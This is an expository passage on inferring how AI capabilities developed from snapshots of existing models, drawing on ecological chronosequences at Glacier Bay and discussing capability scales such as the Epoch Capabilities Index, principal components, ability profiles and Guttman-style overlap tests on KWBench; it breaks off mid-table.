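# Inferring how AI capabilities developed from comparisons of existing systems

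## What a snapshot of AI systems shows and which histories it might stand for

Researchers who want to know how AI capabilities developed often start by comparing the systems that exist today. They give many systems the same tests, rank them by score, and treat the weak systems as examples of early stages and the strong ones as examples of late stages. Ecologists have reasoned this way about dunes and forests since the 1890s. The method is quick because researchers don't have to wait for changes to happen, and sometimes it is the only method available. Its weakness is that quite different histories can produce the same set of systems, and so the same ranking.

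### The systems and the records

Most of these systems are language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers (parameters), that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers first pretrain the model by running it over an enormous body of text, counted in tokens (words or parts of words), and adjusting its parameters to improve its predictions. This produces a base model. Much shorter training on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions, then turns the base model into a fine-tuned variant, and one base model may have many variants. Training compute is the amount of calculation used in training, and it grows with the number of parameters and the amount of text. Developers also save copies of a model partway through training, called checkpoints. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share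 a training recipe and usually differ in size.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A cross-section, or snapshot, is a set of scores from many different systems, none of them tracked over time. A longitudinal record is a series of measurements of the same system as it changes, such as the scores of successive checkpoints from one training run.

Some studies fall between these designs. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave the same 170 tasks to 16 models released between 2019 and 2025. For each model they estimated a time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled human needs) at which the model succeeds half the time. They plotted it against the model's release date, defined as the day the developer first publicly announced it. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 110 minutes for the same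 company's o3. Because every point has a date, the plot resembles a growth curve, but no model appears on it twice. The curve shows improvement in the best models developers offered over time, rather than the development of any single model.

### Two histories and three claims

A training history is the order in which one model acquires capabilities during training. *CxMP* (2026), which introduces a test of the meanings that grammatical patterns carry, gives an example from the OLMo 2 family. In the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, accuracy on a benchmark of grammatical acceptability reached roughly 80% by about 50 billion training tokens and then rose only a point or two. Scores on the meaning test kept rising until the end of training.

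A release history is the order in which capabilities first appear among released models. It need not match the training history of any model. Similarly, pupils today learn decimals years before geometrical proofs, although mathematicians wrote proofs long before they used decimals.

Whichever history is in view, people who read a ranking as a development tend to slide between three claims:

- *Stronger than.* One system scores higher than another. The snapshot supports this directly.
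- *Earlier than.* One capability appeared before another, in a particular training history or in the release history.
- *Needed for.* One capability could not have appeared without another. This is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, so even a complete record of dates does not establish it.

It can be well established that one ability develops before another while it remains a guess that the later one requires the earlier. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) followed two abilities through the checkpoints of the OLMo 2 and Pythia model families. One was reporting plain facts of a short story, such as where a shovel was at the end. The other was the false-belief task, in which an object is moved without a character's knowledge and the model has to predict where that character will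 look for it. Accuracy on the plain facts generally came earlier and stayed higher. Rivière and colleagues regard the first ability as a likely prerequisite for the second, and it is hard to see how a model could track a mistaken belief about a shovel without tracking the shovel. But that argument rests on plausibility, and the same order would appear if plain facts were merely easier to learn.

### The precedent from ecology

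Ecologists call their version of the method a chronosequence, a series of sites of different ages that stands for one site as it ages. Johnson and Miyanishi (2008), in *Testing the assumptions of chronosequences in succession*, explain that the method assumes the sites differ only in age and have had the same history, both in their living things and in soil, climate and other physical conditions. If that holds, an old site once looked the way a young site looks now.

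Their review includes the famous case of Glacier Bay in Alaska, where retreating ice exposed the ground at different times. The youngest ground carried mosses and low herbs, somewhat older ground carried willows and then alder, and the oldest carried spruce and hemlock. Ecologists inferred that alder comes before spruce. Then a study of the soils, which again compared sites of different ages, found more nitrogen where alder grew than on the youngest ground, and textbooks concluded that spruce can establish itself only after alder has enriched the soil. Observations of which plants grew at which sites had led first to a claim about the order in which plants arrive, and then to a claim that spruce depends on alder.

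Two later studies used other methods. Chapin and colleagues planted spruce seeds at the sites and found that germination and seedling survival were not significantly better among the alders than on pioneer ground. Overall, alder held the seedlings back, though it may help spruce once the trees stand above it. Fastie examined tree rings. A spruce that starts in an alder thicket grows slowly until it tops the thicket and then speeds up, and its rings record the change. Spruces on the intermediate sites had this pattern, but those on the three oldest sites did not, which means that no alder thickets stood there when the trees took root.

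The sites differed because they were at different distances from sources of seed. When the ice withdrew, the three oldest sites lay 1.2 to 4.0 kilometres from surviving spruce forest, and the younger sites lay 7.5 to 34.0 kilometres away. Spruce reached the oldest sites quickly, while plants whose seeds travel better colonized the younger sites first, so the oldest sites never went through the stage the younger sites are in now.

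Johnson and Miyanishi conclude that the chronosequence method is not generally useful for studying how vegetation changes. Walker, Wardle and colleagues (2010), in *The use of chronosequences in studies of ecological succession and soil development*, accept the error about alder and spruce but reject this general conclusion. They point out that permanent plots at Glacier Bay have confirmed the early part of the sequence, and that a chronosequence is usually the only tool for studying changes that take thousands of years. They would use one where independent evidence shows that the sites follow the same trajectory, but would distrust it where trajectories diverge. They also find chronosequences more reliable for some properties than for others. On old pastures in Puerto Rico, for example, the number of species and the total plant cover converged over time, but the mix of species did not.

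### The matching assumption for AI systems

Inferring history from a snapshot of AI systems requires assuming that the systems differ only in how far they have come along one shared path. What this means depends on which history is being inferred. For a training history, it means that a weak finished model resembles an early checkpoint of a strong one. For a release history, it means that a model that is weak by today's standards resembles the best models of some earlier year.

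Weaker models tend to be older. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a capability scale, with a single number per model estimated from many benchmarks. The estimates didn't use dates, but later models still tended to score higher. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.880 between capability and release date across 757 models. However, it goes too far to say that weaker models are only older ones.

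Unlike a patch of ground, which keeps ageing, a small model that has finished training will not turn into a large one. In the false-belief experiments of Rivière and colleagues, the smallest OLMo 2 model could not make use of the large amount of text it was trained on. The Pythia models, trained on about a tenth as much text, performed at chance whatever their size. A snapshot would put all of these models at the same early stage, even though the OLMo 2 model was too small and the Pythia models had too little training. Of these two conditions, only too little training is much like being young.

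AI systems also differ in their training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how models form during training and concludes that the statistics of the data strongly constrain the order in which capabilities appear. Language models learn words in an order that depends mainly on how often the words occur, while for children concreteness and word length matter as well. The review also describes an experiment in which O'Brien's group filtered text about biological hazards out of the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The filtered models did not acquire the targeted knowledge, so a test of it would rank them with primitive systems, even though the researchers created the gap deliberately.

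Models also differ in how they were trained. Fine-tuning markedly improved the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on the version of the false-belief task that gives no verbal hint about beliefs, so comparing one developer's base model with another's fine-tuned model mixes progress with the effects of fine-tuning.

Differences in developers' goals may also affect how their models compare. Ho and colleagues used their scale to predict each model's score on each benchmark, then compared the predictions with the actual scores. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark, and at least one of them did worse on the coding one. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. Epoch AI's separate analysis,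 *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found one large general component and a small second one, roughly "good at tasks that require acting in many steps, bad at vision", which was only borderline significant. Both results are consistent with developers mostly making similar progress with small differences, but even small differences are enough to change the order of two particular capabilities.

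Even the part of the ranking that follows release date has mixed causes. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), release date accounts for about half of the variation in the leading capability factor (R² = 0.505), but later models are probably also larger, so the two effects are hard to separate. Epoch AI likewise notes that general capability correlates strongly with both training compute and release date. At Glacier Bay, a site's age was similarly correlated with its distance from spruce seed, and the seed mattered rather than the age. The Puerto Rican pastures suggest by analogy that a snapshot is a better guide to how capable past systems were overall than to which capability came first.

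### One snapshot, several histories

Suppose that a system can have any of three capabilities, A, B and C, and that the four systems available today have the capability sets {A}, {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, B, C}. At least four release histories could have produced this snapshot.

| History | Order of releases | Order in which capabilities first appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Branching | {A}; then {A, B} from one developer and {A, C} from another; then {A, B, C} | A, then B and C on separate branches |
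| B dropped | {A}; {A, B}; {A, B, C}; then {A, C}, a cheap model whose developer left out the data for B | A, B, C |
| C dropped | {A}; {A, C}; {A, B, C}; then {A, B}, a cheap model whose developer left out the data for C | A, C, B |
| B first | {B}, which its developer later withdrew; {A, B}; {A}; {A, C}; {A, B, C} | B, A, C |

The "stronger than" claims are the same in every row. {A, B, C} can do everything the other systems can, and {A} can do the least. {A, B} and {A, C} are unranked because each can do something the other cannot. An ordering that leaves some pairs unranked is called a partial order. The snapshot shows almost nothing about timing, including whether B came before C.

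It also makes A look like the foundation, because no available system has B or C without A. This impression is false in the "B first" history. While {B} was available, anyone could see that a system can have B without A, but {B} was the only counterexample, and its developer has withdrawn it. Developers tend to retire their oldest systems first, so the missing evidence is mostly about the start of a history.

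The snapshot does allow some negative conclusions about dependence. {A, B} and {A, C} prove that a finished system can have B without C, or C without B. But models can lose abilities during training. Barez and colleagues describe experiments on artificial data in which the ability to learn from examples in the prompt arose and later faded, while the training error was still falling. So a finished model without C may have had C when it acquired B.

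Four kinds of added fact would help decide between the histories:

- *Dates.* If {A, C} came out after {A, B, C}, the branching history is wrong. Dates expose the "B first" history only if the list of releases includes systems that are no longer available.
- *Descent.* Knowing which model a developer built from which would show whether {A, C} is a reduced copy of {A, B, C} or the work of a team that never had B. Two such systems could have the same scores and the same release date.
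- *Checkpoints.* Saved copies of {A, B, C} would show whether that model learned B before C. This settles one training history. The release history could still have run the other way.
- *Experiments.* To find out whether B needs A, one has to prevent A from forming and see whether B still appears. Barez and colleagues describe the forked-run experiment, in which researchers continue training several times from one checkpoint, change a single factor, and compare the resulting models.

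Walker and colleagues similarly ask ecologists to obtain historical, observational or experimental data before drawing firm conclusions about stages missing from a chronosequence.

### Known dates and surviving models

People who study AI are better placed than most who work from snapshots, because a model's release date is usually public. *The Price of Intelligence*, for example, includes 757 dated models. An ecologist may have to estimate the age of a site from tree rings, lichens, pollen or the decay of potassium into argon. However, a release date marks an announcement, and a capability may exist inside a company for months beforehand. For a few model families, including OLMo 2 and Pythia, the developers have also published checkpoints, which give anyone a longitudinal record to study.

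Many old models still run, so researchers can test them directly, whereas ecologists cannot go back to the Glacier Bay of 1900. Kwa and colleagues tested GPT-2, released in 2019, on tasks they assembled years later. But access depends on a model's owner. OpenAI no longer offered the original versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so they tested the closest available models, which OpenAI advertises as equivalent in performance, and plotted the results at the original release dates. Two points on their curve therefore combine one model's release date with another model's score.

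Old models that are still available are tested less, so their capability estimates are less precise. In *The Price of Intelligence*, the uncertainty fell by about half between models released in 2024 and models released in 2026, because laboratories and leaderboards run the newest models on more benchmarks. The paper had instead predicted that its estimates would be least precise for the newest models, because the strongest systems score near the top of each benchmark.

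## Ordering existing systems on one capability scale

AI systems are hard to rank on one scale because evaluators run each model on only a small part of the available benchmarks, and any one benchmark separates models only within a limited range. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. Similarly, o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. To put all these models in one order, researchers have to combine benchmarks of different difficulty, and the order depends partly on how they combine them.

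### One number per model

The equation that Ho and colleagues use resembles those of item response theory, a branch of statistics in which test designers estimate people's ability and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. Item response theory works with single answers to single questions. Ho and colleagues work with a model's average score on a whole benchmark, because many benchmarks have no published results for individual questions. Their equation is:

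score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty in the same units. Each benchmark also has a slope, α, which determines how steeply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Scores flatten out near 100% far above that point and near 0% far below it.

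Suppose an invented benchmark has α = 2 and D = 1.60. Ho and colleagues estimate the capability of GPT-4 (the March 2023 version) at 1.60, so its predicted score is 50%. They estimate GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, at 2.65. That is 1.05 above the benchmark's difficulty, and multiplying by the slope gives 2.10. Since σ(2.10) is about 0.89, GPT-5 should score about 89%. A future model as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above GPT-4 would score 98.5%. The first step adds 39 points and the second, equally large in capability, adds fewer than 10, so the equation accounts for scores bunching together near the top of a benchmark.

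The slope depends partly on how the designers mix easy and hard questions. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off for a benchmark of a thousand questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, the curve would be steep, and the benchmark would separate models near that level very well but others poorly. If the difficulty varies widely, the curve would be shallow. The benchmark would cover a wide range of models but have few questions at each level, so its results would be noisier.

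### Building the scale

Ho and colleagues concentrated on highly cited models and left out systems tuned for one benchmark. For example, developers have entered many versions of models wrapped in specialized software in SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a system can fix real software bugs. These entries seldom have scores on other benchmarks, so one high score could make a system look more capable in general than it is.

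Ho and colleagues used 38 benchmarks, a selection they think probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI ran some of these tests itself under consistent conditions and collected results for the others from outside sources.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth, and fitted the equation to those alone. They could still compare models that had no benchmark in common, because other models' scores linked the benchmarks. Suppose GPT-5 scores 50% on a second invented benchmark. That benchmark's difficulty then equals GPT-5's capability, 2.65. If a new model scores 27% on it, and the slope is again 2, the new model's capability is about 2.15. It ranks above GPT-4 even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

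These links are weak for a model with few scores, so Ho and colleagues dropped every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. When they loosened this rule, the estimates stayed similar overall, but more of them were surprisingly high or low.

Whether to leave a missing score out or enter a zero is not always obvious. Some models cannot process images and so have no meaningful score on a vision benchmark. In *General capability*, a critique of the common measures of AI progress, Lewis (2026) believes that Epoch AI ignores vision benchmarks for these models. Lewis compares the question to giving a blind person a standard IQ test. A score of zero would be an absurd measure of intelligence, but it would reflect real difficulty with many activities. A model without vision will rank higher if researchers leave the score out than if they enter a zero.

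A computer fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on large values. This takes a few seconds. Nobody sets the difficulties by hand. A benchmark is rated hard if capable models do badly on it, and a model is rated capable if it does well on hard benchmarks. These ratings depend on each other, but they can be estimated together because there are more equations than unknowns, with 1,324 scores for 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes.

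The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or its unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, because only the differences between them matter. Halving every capability and difficulty while doubling every slope also changes no prediction. In the invented example, GPT-5 would then be 0.525 units above the benchmark instead of 1.05, and the slope would be 4 instead of 2, so their product would still be 2.10. Ho and colleagues fixed both the zero point and the unit by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. Using other benchmarks as the anchor changed their estimates very little.

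The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so a capability of 2.65 means little without familiar models for comparison. At its high setting, o1-mini has a capability of 2.16, about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The average R² (roughly, the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for) was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. Some of the remaining error may come from specialisation. Ho and colleagues also checked that the ranking matches users' experience, for instance that it places GPT-5 above o3. This is weaker evidence, since the same benchmark results probably influence people's impressions of models.

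### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies this method in a regularly updated ranking, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks. A model needs at least four scores to be included. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the scale's zero and unit, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for the Celsius scale. Epoch AI fits all the data jointly, so new results can slightly change the value of a model that nobody has retested.

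Some raw scores need correcting first. Random guessing earns 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index rescales such scores so that guessing counts as zero, which would turn a raw 62.5% into 50%. The index also corrects for known errors in the tests. For example, the first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of about 40%, so the index raises its scores to make the highest attainable result count as full marks.

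The fitting procedure has changed as well. Epoch AI's *Methodology* keeps the logistic equation but estimates its terms with Bayesian statistics, which yields a range of plausible values for each model as well as a single estimate. The ranges show how firm the order is. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* gives these values for three models:

| Model | Index value | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 142.67 | 140.92 to 143.72 |
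| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 144.63 | 142.62 to 147.29 |
| o3 | 147.06 | 145.34 to 148.51 |

The intervals for o1 and o3 do not overlap, which is good evidence that o3 ranks higher. The interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro overlaps both. Its middle position is the best estimate, but it is weak evidence for reading the ranking as a series of stages.

### Principal components

An older statistical method needs no assumption about S-shaped curves. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 model families on eight benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability. They restricted the main analysis to base models to avoid the complications of fine-tuning. They estimated the missing scores, less than 1% of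 the total, from the pattern in the rest of the table.

Each model is a point whose eight coordinates are its benchmark scores. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, called the first component. A model's position along it is a weighted sum of its eight scores. The second component is the direction at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining spread, and so on. If all eight scores rose and fell in fixed proportion to one another, the points would lie on a line and the first component would capture all the spread.

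For the models of 2024, the first component captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97%. All the benchmarks contributed to the first component, which Ruan and colleagues call general capability. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflected programming. These figures describe one past generation of base models on eight benchmarks, and Ruan and colleagues warn that this kind of analysis depends heavily on which models and benchmarks it includes.

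The method has some clear advantages. It computes each model's position directly from its scores, while Ho and colleagues have to estimate capability as a hidden quantity. It also shows how much of the variation a single ranking leaves out, which was about a fifth here. The ranking has some outside support too, because Ruan and colleagues did not use training compute to calculate the first component, yet within each model family it rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9).

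However, principal component analysis needs a nearly complete table. Four fifths of the cells in Ho and colleagues' data were empty, so filling them in would have meant analysing mostly estimates. The method also gives a percentage point the same weight anywhere on a benchmark's scale. It treats a rise from 94% to 99% the same as a rise from 50% to 55%, although under the logistic equation the first represents about nine times as large a gain in capability. This makes the method less suitable for ranking models that range from very weak to very strong, because many of them will score near the bottom or top of any one benchmark.

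### Ability profiles

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, object to both approaches. They argue that the numbers from factor analysis (a relative of principal component analysis) and item response theory are hard to interpret and depend strongly on which systems and benchmarks the researcher includes. Their own method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels; preprint 2025, published 2026), starts from what each question requires.

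Zhou and colleagues wrote scoring guides for 18 kinds of demand a question can make. Eleven concern cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five concern areas of knowledge. The other two are how unusual a question is and how much material it contains. Both can make a question harder without requiring more ability. For example, ten simple additions marked as a single question are harder to get entirely right than one addition, but they need no more skill at arithmetic. Each guide runs from level 0, where the question makes no such demand, to level 5 and above. A false-belief task like those Rivière and colleagues used might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

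A language model then used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and Zhou and colleagues checked its ratings against human ones. To profile an AI system, they run it on these questions and plot its success rate against the level of each demand. They derive one ability level from each of the 18 curves. Demands and abilities are on the same scales, so they can be compared directly. In their example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four dimensions should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question requires level 4 on the second dimension and the system has only level 2.

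A profile of this kind doesn't change when a new system comes out, and it both predicts and explains failures. Zhou and colleagues report that the demand levels predicted success on individual questions better than the methods they compared them with, especially for unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. Among the 15 language models they tested, knowledge depended mostly on model size, while models designed to reason at length before answering did better on reasoning and on understanding other minds, a difference that a single capability number would hide.

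The main drawback of ability profiles for reconstructing a history is that a system has to answer the questions to get one, so a retired model known only from published averages cannot be profiled. Profiles also don't automatically yield a ranking. If one model has more knowledge and another reasons better, the result is only a partial order, and a researcher would have to decide how much each ability counts to rank them.

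### Choices that change the ranking

On Ho and colleagues' scale, the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of each other, less than a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Small decisions about the data can change the order of models this close together.

Many recent models can spend more or less computation on reasoning before they answer, so a ranking has to account for these effort settings. The Epoch Capabilities Index takes a model's highest score on each benchmark at any setting, to capture the upper end of what it can do. But a model's best setting may differ between benchmarks, so its combined scores may not describe any single setting that a user could choose. Models tested at more settings also have more chances of a lucky high score. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) instead treats each setting as a separate system, so the same model appears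 at several points in the ranking, and other models may fall between its low-effort and high-effort versions. Using the best score seems natural for measuring what developers had achieved by a given date, but it is less suitable for measuring what a model gained from training, because part of the difference between models' scores may come from the computation used to answer.

Scores also depend on the wording of the prompt, the software around the model and the amount of computation allowed, and outside sources generally don't keep these the same for every model. Developers may publish only their best results. To limit this bias, Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad scores.

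Ho and colleagues looked for signs that developers were gaming the tests. They estimated capabilities once from benchmarks that leading laboratories report and once from benchmarks they do not. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher on average, but randomly dividing the benchmarks often produced differences as large, so the difference was not statistically significant. However, 0.12 units is more than half the spread of the top ten, so if the effect is real and some developers benefit more than others, it could change their order. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) are more aggressively optimised for benchmarks.

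How designers group questions into benchmarks also affects the ranking. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two of similar difficulty would give the same questions about twice as much weight in the fit.

The difficulty of a benchmark is hard to estimate when no model can yet solve it. Suppose the most capable model, at 2.65, scores only 2% on a new benchmark. If the slope is 2, the benchmark's difficulty is about 4.60. If the slope is 4, the difficulty is about 3.62. These two possibilities imply very different scores for the next generation of models, but they are hard to tell apart while every score is close to zero. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Scores this low are also weak evidence of how the models rank, because a couple of lucky answers can put one ahead of another.

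Nearly solved benchmarks have the same weakness. On the invented benchmark with a slope of 2, raising a score from 49% to 51% corresponds to 0.04 units of capability, while raising it from 97% to 99% corresponds to 0.56 units, more than half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. One or two faulty questions could therefore change a capability estimate much more near the top of a benchmark than in the middle.

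### Order and distance

Even if the order is right, the gaps between models' scores may not measure how much better one model is than another. Epoch AI claims that its scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis argues that benchmark scores can show which of two models is better but not by how much.

A test score that is only loosely connected to an ability can support a ranking, but the connection would have to be almost exact to show how large the differences are. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to conclude that the first is 50% better.

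The distances between models depend on the curve assumed to relate capability to score. With a logistic curve of slope 1, a model that scores 27% on a benchmark is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 88% is two units above it, so the models are three units apart. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted about as well as the logistic curve (R² of 0.868 against 0.864). Lewis accepts that the choice between such curves makes little difference to the broad picture, but is more troubled by the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. There is no obvious reason why tests of chess, science and programming should all behave this way. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models, and any spacing that preserves that order is consistent with them.

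The time horizons of Kwa and colleagues show how much the spacing can vary. Ho and colleagues found that a model's time horizon in minutes is roughly exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is its capability. For three of their models, the formula gives:

| Model | Capability | Time horizon from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | about 4 minutes |
| o1-mini (high) | 2.16 | about 30 minutes |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | about 180 minutes |

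o1-mini is just over halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in capability units, but only about 15% of the way in minutes. Using the formula to rewrite the scoring equation in minutes would not change the predicted benchmark scores or the order of the models. Benchmark scores therefore cannot show which spacing is the true one.

A fitted scale sorts the models and also predicts results that were not used to fit it. Ho and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, repeatedly hiding a tenth of the data, fitting the equation to the rest and predicting the hidden part. They report that the logistic curve and the cut-off line did similarly well, although they don't make clear whether the R² values above are for the hidden scores. They also tested the link to time horizons, which were not used to build the scale. They fitted the formula to about 60% of the models that had both measurements and validated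 it on the rest, with an R² of 0.85. The median R² for single benchmarks in the same test was 0.62.

Unlike a plain ranking, the scale can predict that GPT-5 would score 89% on a benchmark rather than 60%. Under the equation, each extra unit of capability multiplies the odds of success on a benchmark with a slope of 2 by about 7.4, whatever the model's starting capability. The gaps between models are therefore useful for predicting benchmark scores, but they are poor evidence of how much progress was made, since the version of the scale in minutes predicts the scores equally well. A researcher who reads the ranking as a history can ask which models represent earlier and later stages, but shouldn't assume that equal gaps represent equal stages.

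Comparing gaps may still be informative when they are very unequal. Lewis says that people can often rank differences that they cannot measure. For example, the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. Similarly, it is fairly safe to say that GPT-4 and GPT-5 are further apart in capability than o3 and o4-mini, which differ by 0.04 units on the scale of Ho and colleagues.

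Lewis also reports a puzzle raised by Joel Michell, a critic of measurement in psychology. If every test item had a sharp threshold, so that all models above it succeeded and all models below it failed, the results would form a perfect nested order, or Guttman scale. But they wouldn't show how far apart the thresholds were. A fitted scale gets its distances only from partial success, which is informative only if it reflects the models' ability rather than noise in the tests.

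## Testing whether one order fits or development has branched

A capability scale puts every model in a single order, even if no single order fits them. If development followed one path, a stronger model should be able to do everything a weaker one can, and more. If it branched, two models may each have abilities that the other lacks, and their overall scores won't show this. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to look at which tasks each model solves as well as how many.

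### Counting exceptions to a nested order

In a nested order, or Guttman scale, a model's total determines which tasks it solved. A model that solved three tasks must have solved the three easiest. These four invented models come close to that pattern:

| Model | Task A | Task B | Task C | Task D | Task E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 4 |
| Q | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 3 |
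| R | yes | yes | no | yes | no | 3 |
| S | yes | yes | no | no | no | 2 |
| Models that solved it | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | |

Q and R are the exception. Q solves C but not D, and R solves D but not C, so neither model's set of solved tasks contains the other's.

One way to measure the misfit is to count errors, meaning the smallest number of cells that would have to change to make the whole table nested. Here one is enough. If R also solved C, it would match P, and the sets of P, R, Q and S would fit inside one another. The coefficient of reproducibility is the share of cells that can stay as they are:

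1 − errors / cells = 1 − 1/20 = 0.95

By the usual convention, a table with a coefficient of at least 0.90 counts as a Guttman scale, so this one passes easily. But that is no evidence of a nested order, because the row and column totals alone guarantee a coefficient this high. All four models solve A and B, and none solves E. P's total of 4 means that it also solves C and D, and S's total of 2 means that it solves neither. C and D have two solvers each, and P is one of them, so one of Q and R solves C and the other solves D. Only two tables therefore have these totals, the one above and the one in which Q and R swap tasks, and both have a coefficient of 0.95.

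Very easy and impossible tasks make the problem worse. Tasks A, B and E can't produce an exception, but they account for 12 of the 20 cells. Without them, the coefficient is 1 − 1/8, or 0.875.

For larger tables, a computer can estimate what coefficient the totals alone would produce. It finds two models and two tasks where each model solves a different one of the tasks and fails the other, then swaps their results, which leaves every total unchanged. After thousands of swaps, it recalculates the coefficient. Repeating this process gives a range of values expected by chance. The real table is evidence for one order only if its coefficient is clearly above that range.

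### Overlap on KWBench

Most benchmark reports give only totals. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) also compares which tasks the models passed. Its 223 tasks come from professional work, such as assessing a takeover offer or writing a performance plan for a difficult employee. Each has a catch that the instructions don't mention but an experienced practitioner should notice. Another language model judges the answers against yes-or-no criteria, and a model fails the task if it misses any of the five mandatory ones.

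Of the 16 models Maloo tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 61 passes, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came second with 47. Both passed 26 of the same tasks, Opus 4.6 alone passed another 35, and GPT-5.4 alone passed another 21. The overlap was therefore 26 of the 82 tasks that at least one of them passed, or 32%. If the order were perfectly nested, Opus 4.6 would have passed all 47 tasks that GPT-5.4 passed, and the overlap would have been 47/61, or 77%.

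The pattern extends beyond this pair. Among eight leading models, pairs overlapped by 29% on average and by no more than 45%. Of the 113 tasks that at least one of the eight passed, 44 were passed by only one model and two by all eight. The other eight models passed three tasks that none of the leading eight did.

The coefficient of reproducibility would not have shown any of this. For the top two models, there are 446 cells and 21 errors (the tasks that only GPT-5.4 passed), so the coefficient is 0.95. If the two sets of passes were unrelated, they would have about 13 tasks in common and there would be about 34 errors, so the coefficient would still be 0.92. Both values are above the conventional threshold of 0.90 because most cells are failures.

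It is more informative to compare the number of shared passes with both the number expected by chance, 13, and the number in a nested order, 47. The actual number, 26, is about 38% of the way from the first to the second. Even 38% may overstate how close the results are to a nested order, because nearly half the tasks were failed by every model. If we count only the 113 tasks that at least one of the leading eight models passed, we would expect about 25 shared passes by chance. That baseline is probably too high, because excluding tasks that every model failed removes cases where the two models agree. Still, the evidence that these two models share an order of difficulty is weak.

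### How much of the gap could be noise

Maloo acknowledges that a single dimension with measurement noise could still explain the results. A model may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so the sets of tasks it passes on two runs won't overlap completely.

Maloo ran every model three times and kept the run with the best overall score. The best and worst runs typically differed by only one to three percentage points. However, a model could pass a different set of 61 tasks in each run, and Maloo doesn't report how often results on individual tasks changed.

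We can calculate how unstable the results would have to be for the two models to share one order. Suppose they do, and that GPT-5.4's chance of passing any task is 77% of Opus 4.6's. On average, a run of Opus 4.6 and a run of GPT-5.4 would then have 77% as many passes in common as two runs of Opus 4.6. To get the observed 26, two runs of Opus 4.6 would have to share about 34 of the 61 passes in each run, an overlap of only 38%.

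Repeated runs on coding benchmarks suggest that such instability is extreme but possible. For several of Alibaba's Qwen models, *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports pass@1, the share of tasks solved in a single run, and pass@2, which normally means the share solved in at least one of two runs. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests software repair, Qwen3.5 27B scored 47.44% on pass@1 and 66.06% on pass@2. If pass@2 has its usual meaning, the model solved 2 × 47.44 − 66.06 = 28.82% of the tasks in both runs, which is 44% of the tasks it solved at least once. The same calculation gives between 61% and 76% for the five other models on that benchmark.

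If Opus 4.6 were as unstable on KWBench as these models were on SWE-bench Pro, the assumption of one shared order would predict the following:

| Overlap between two runs of Opus 4.6 | Predicted overlap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
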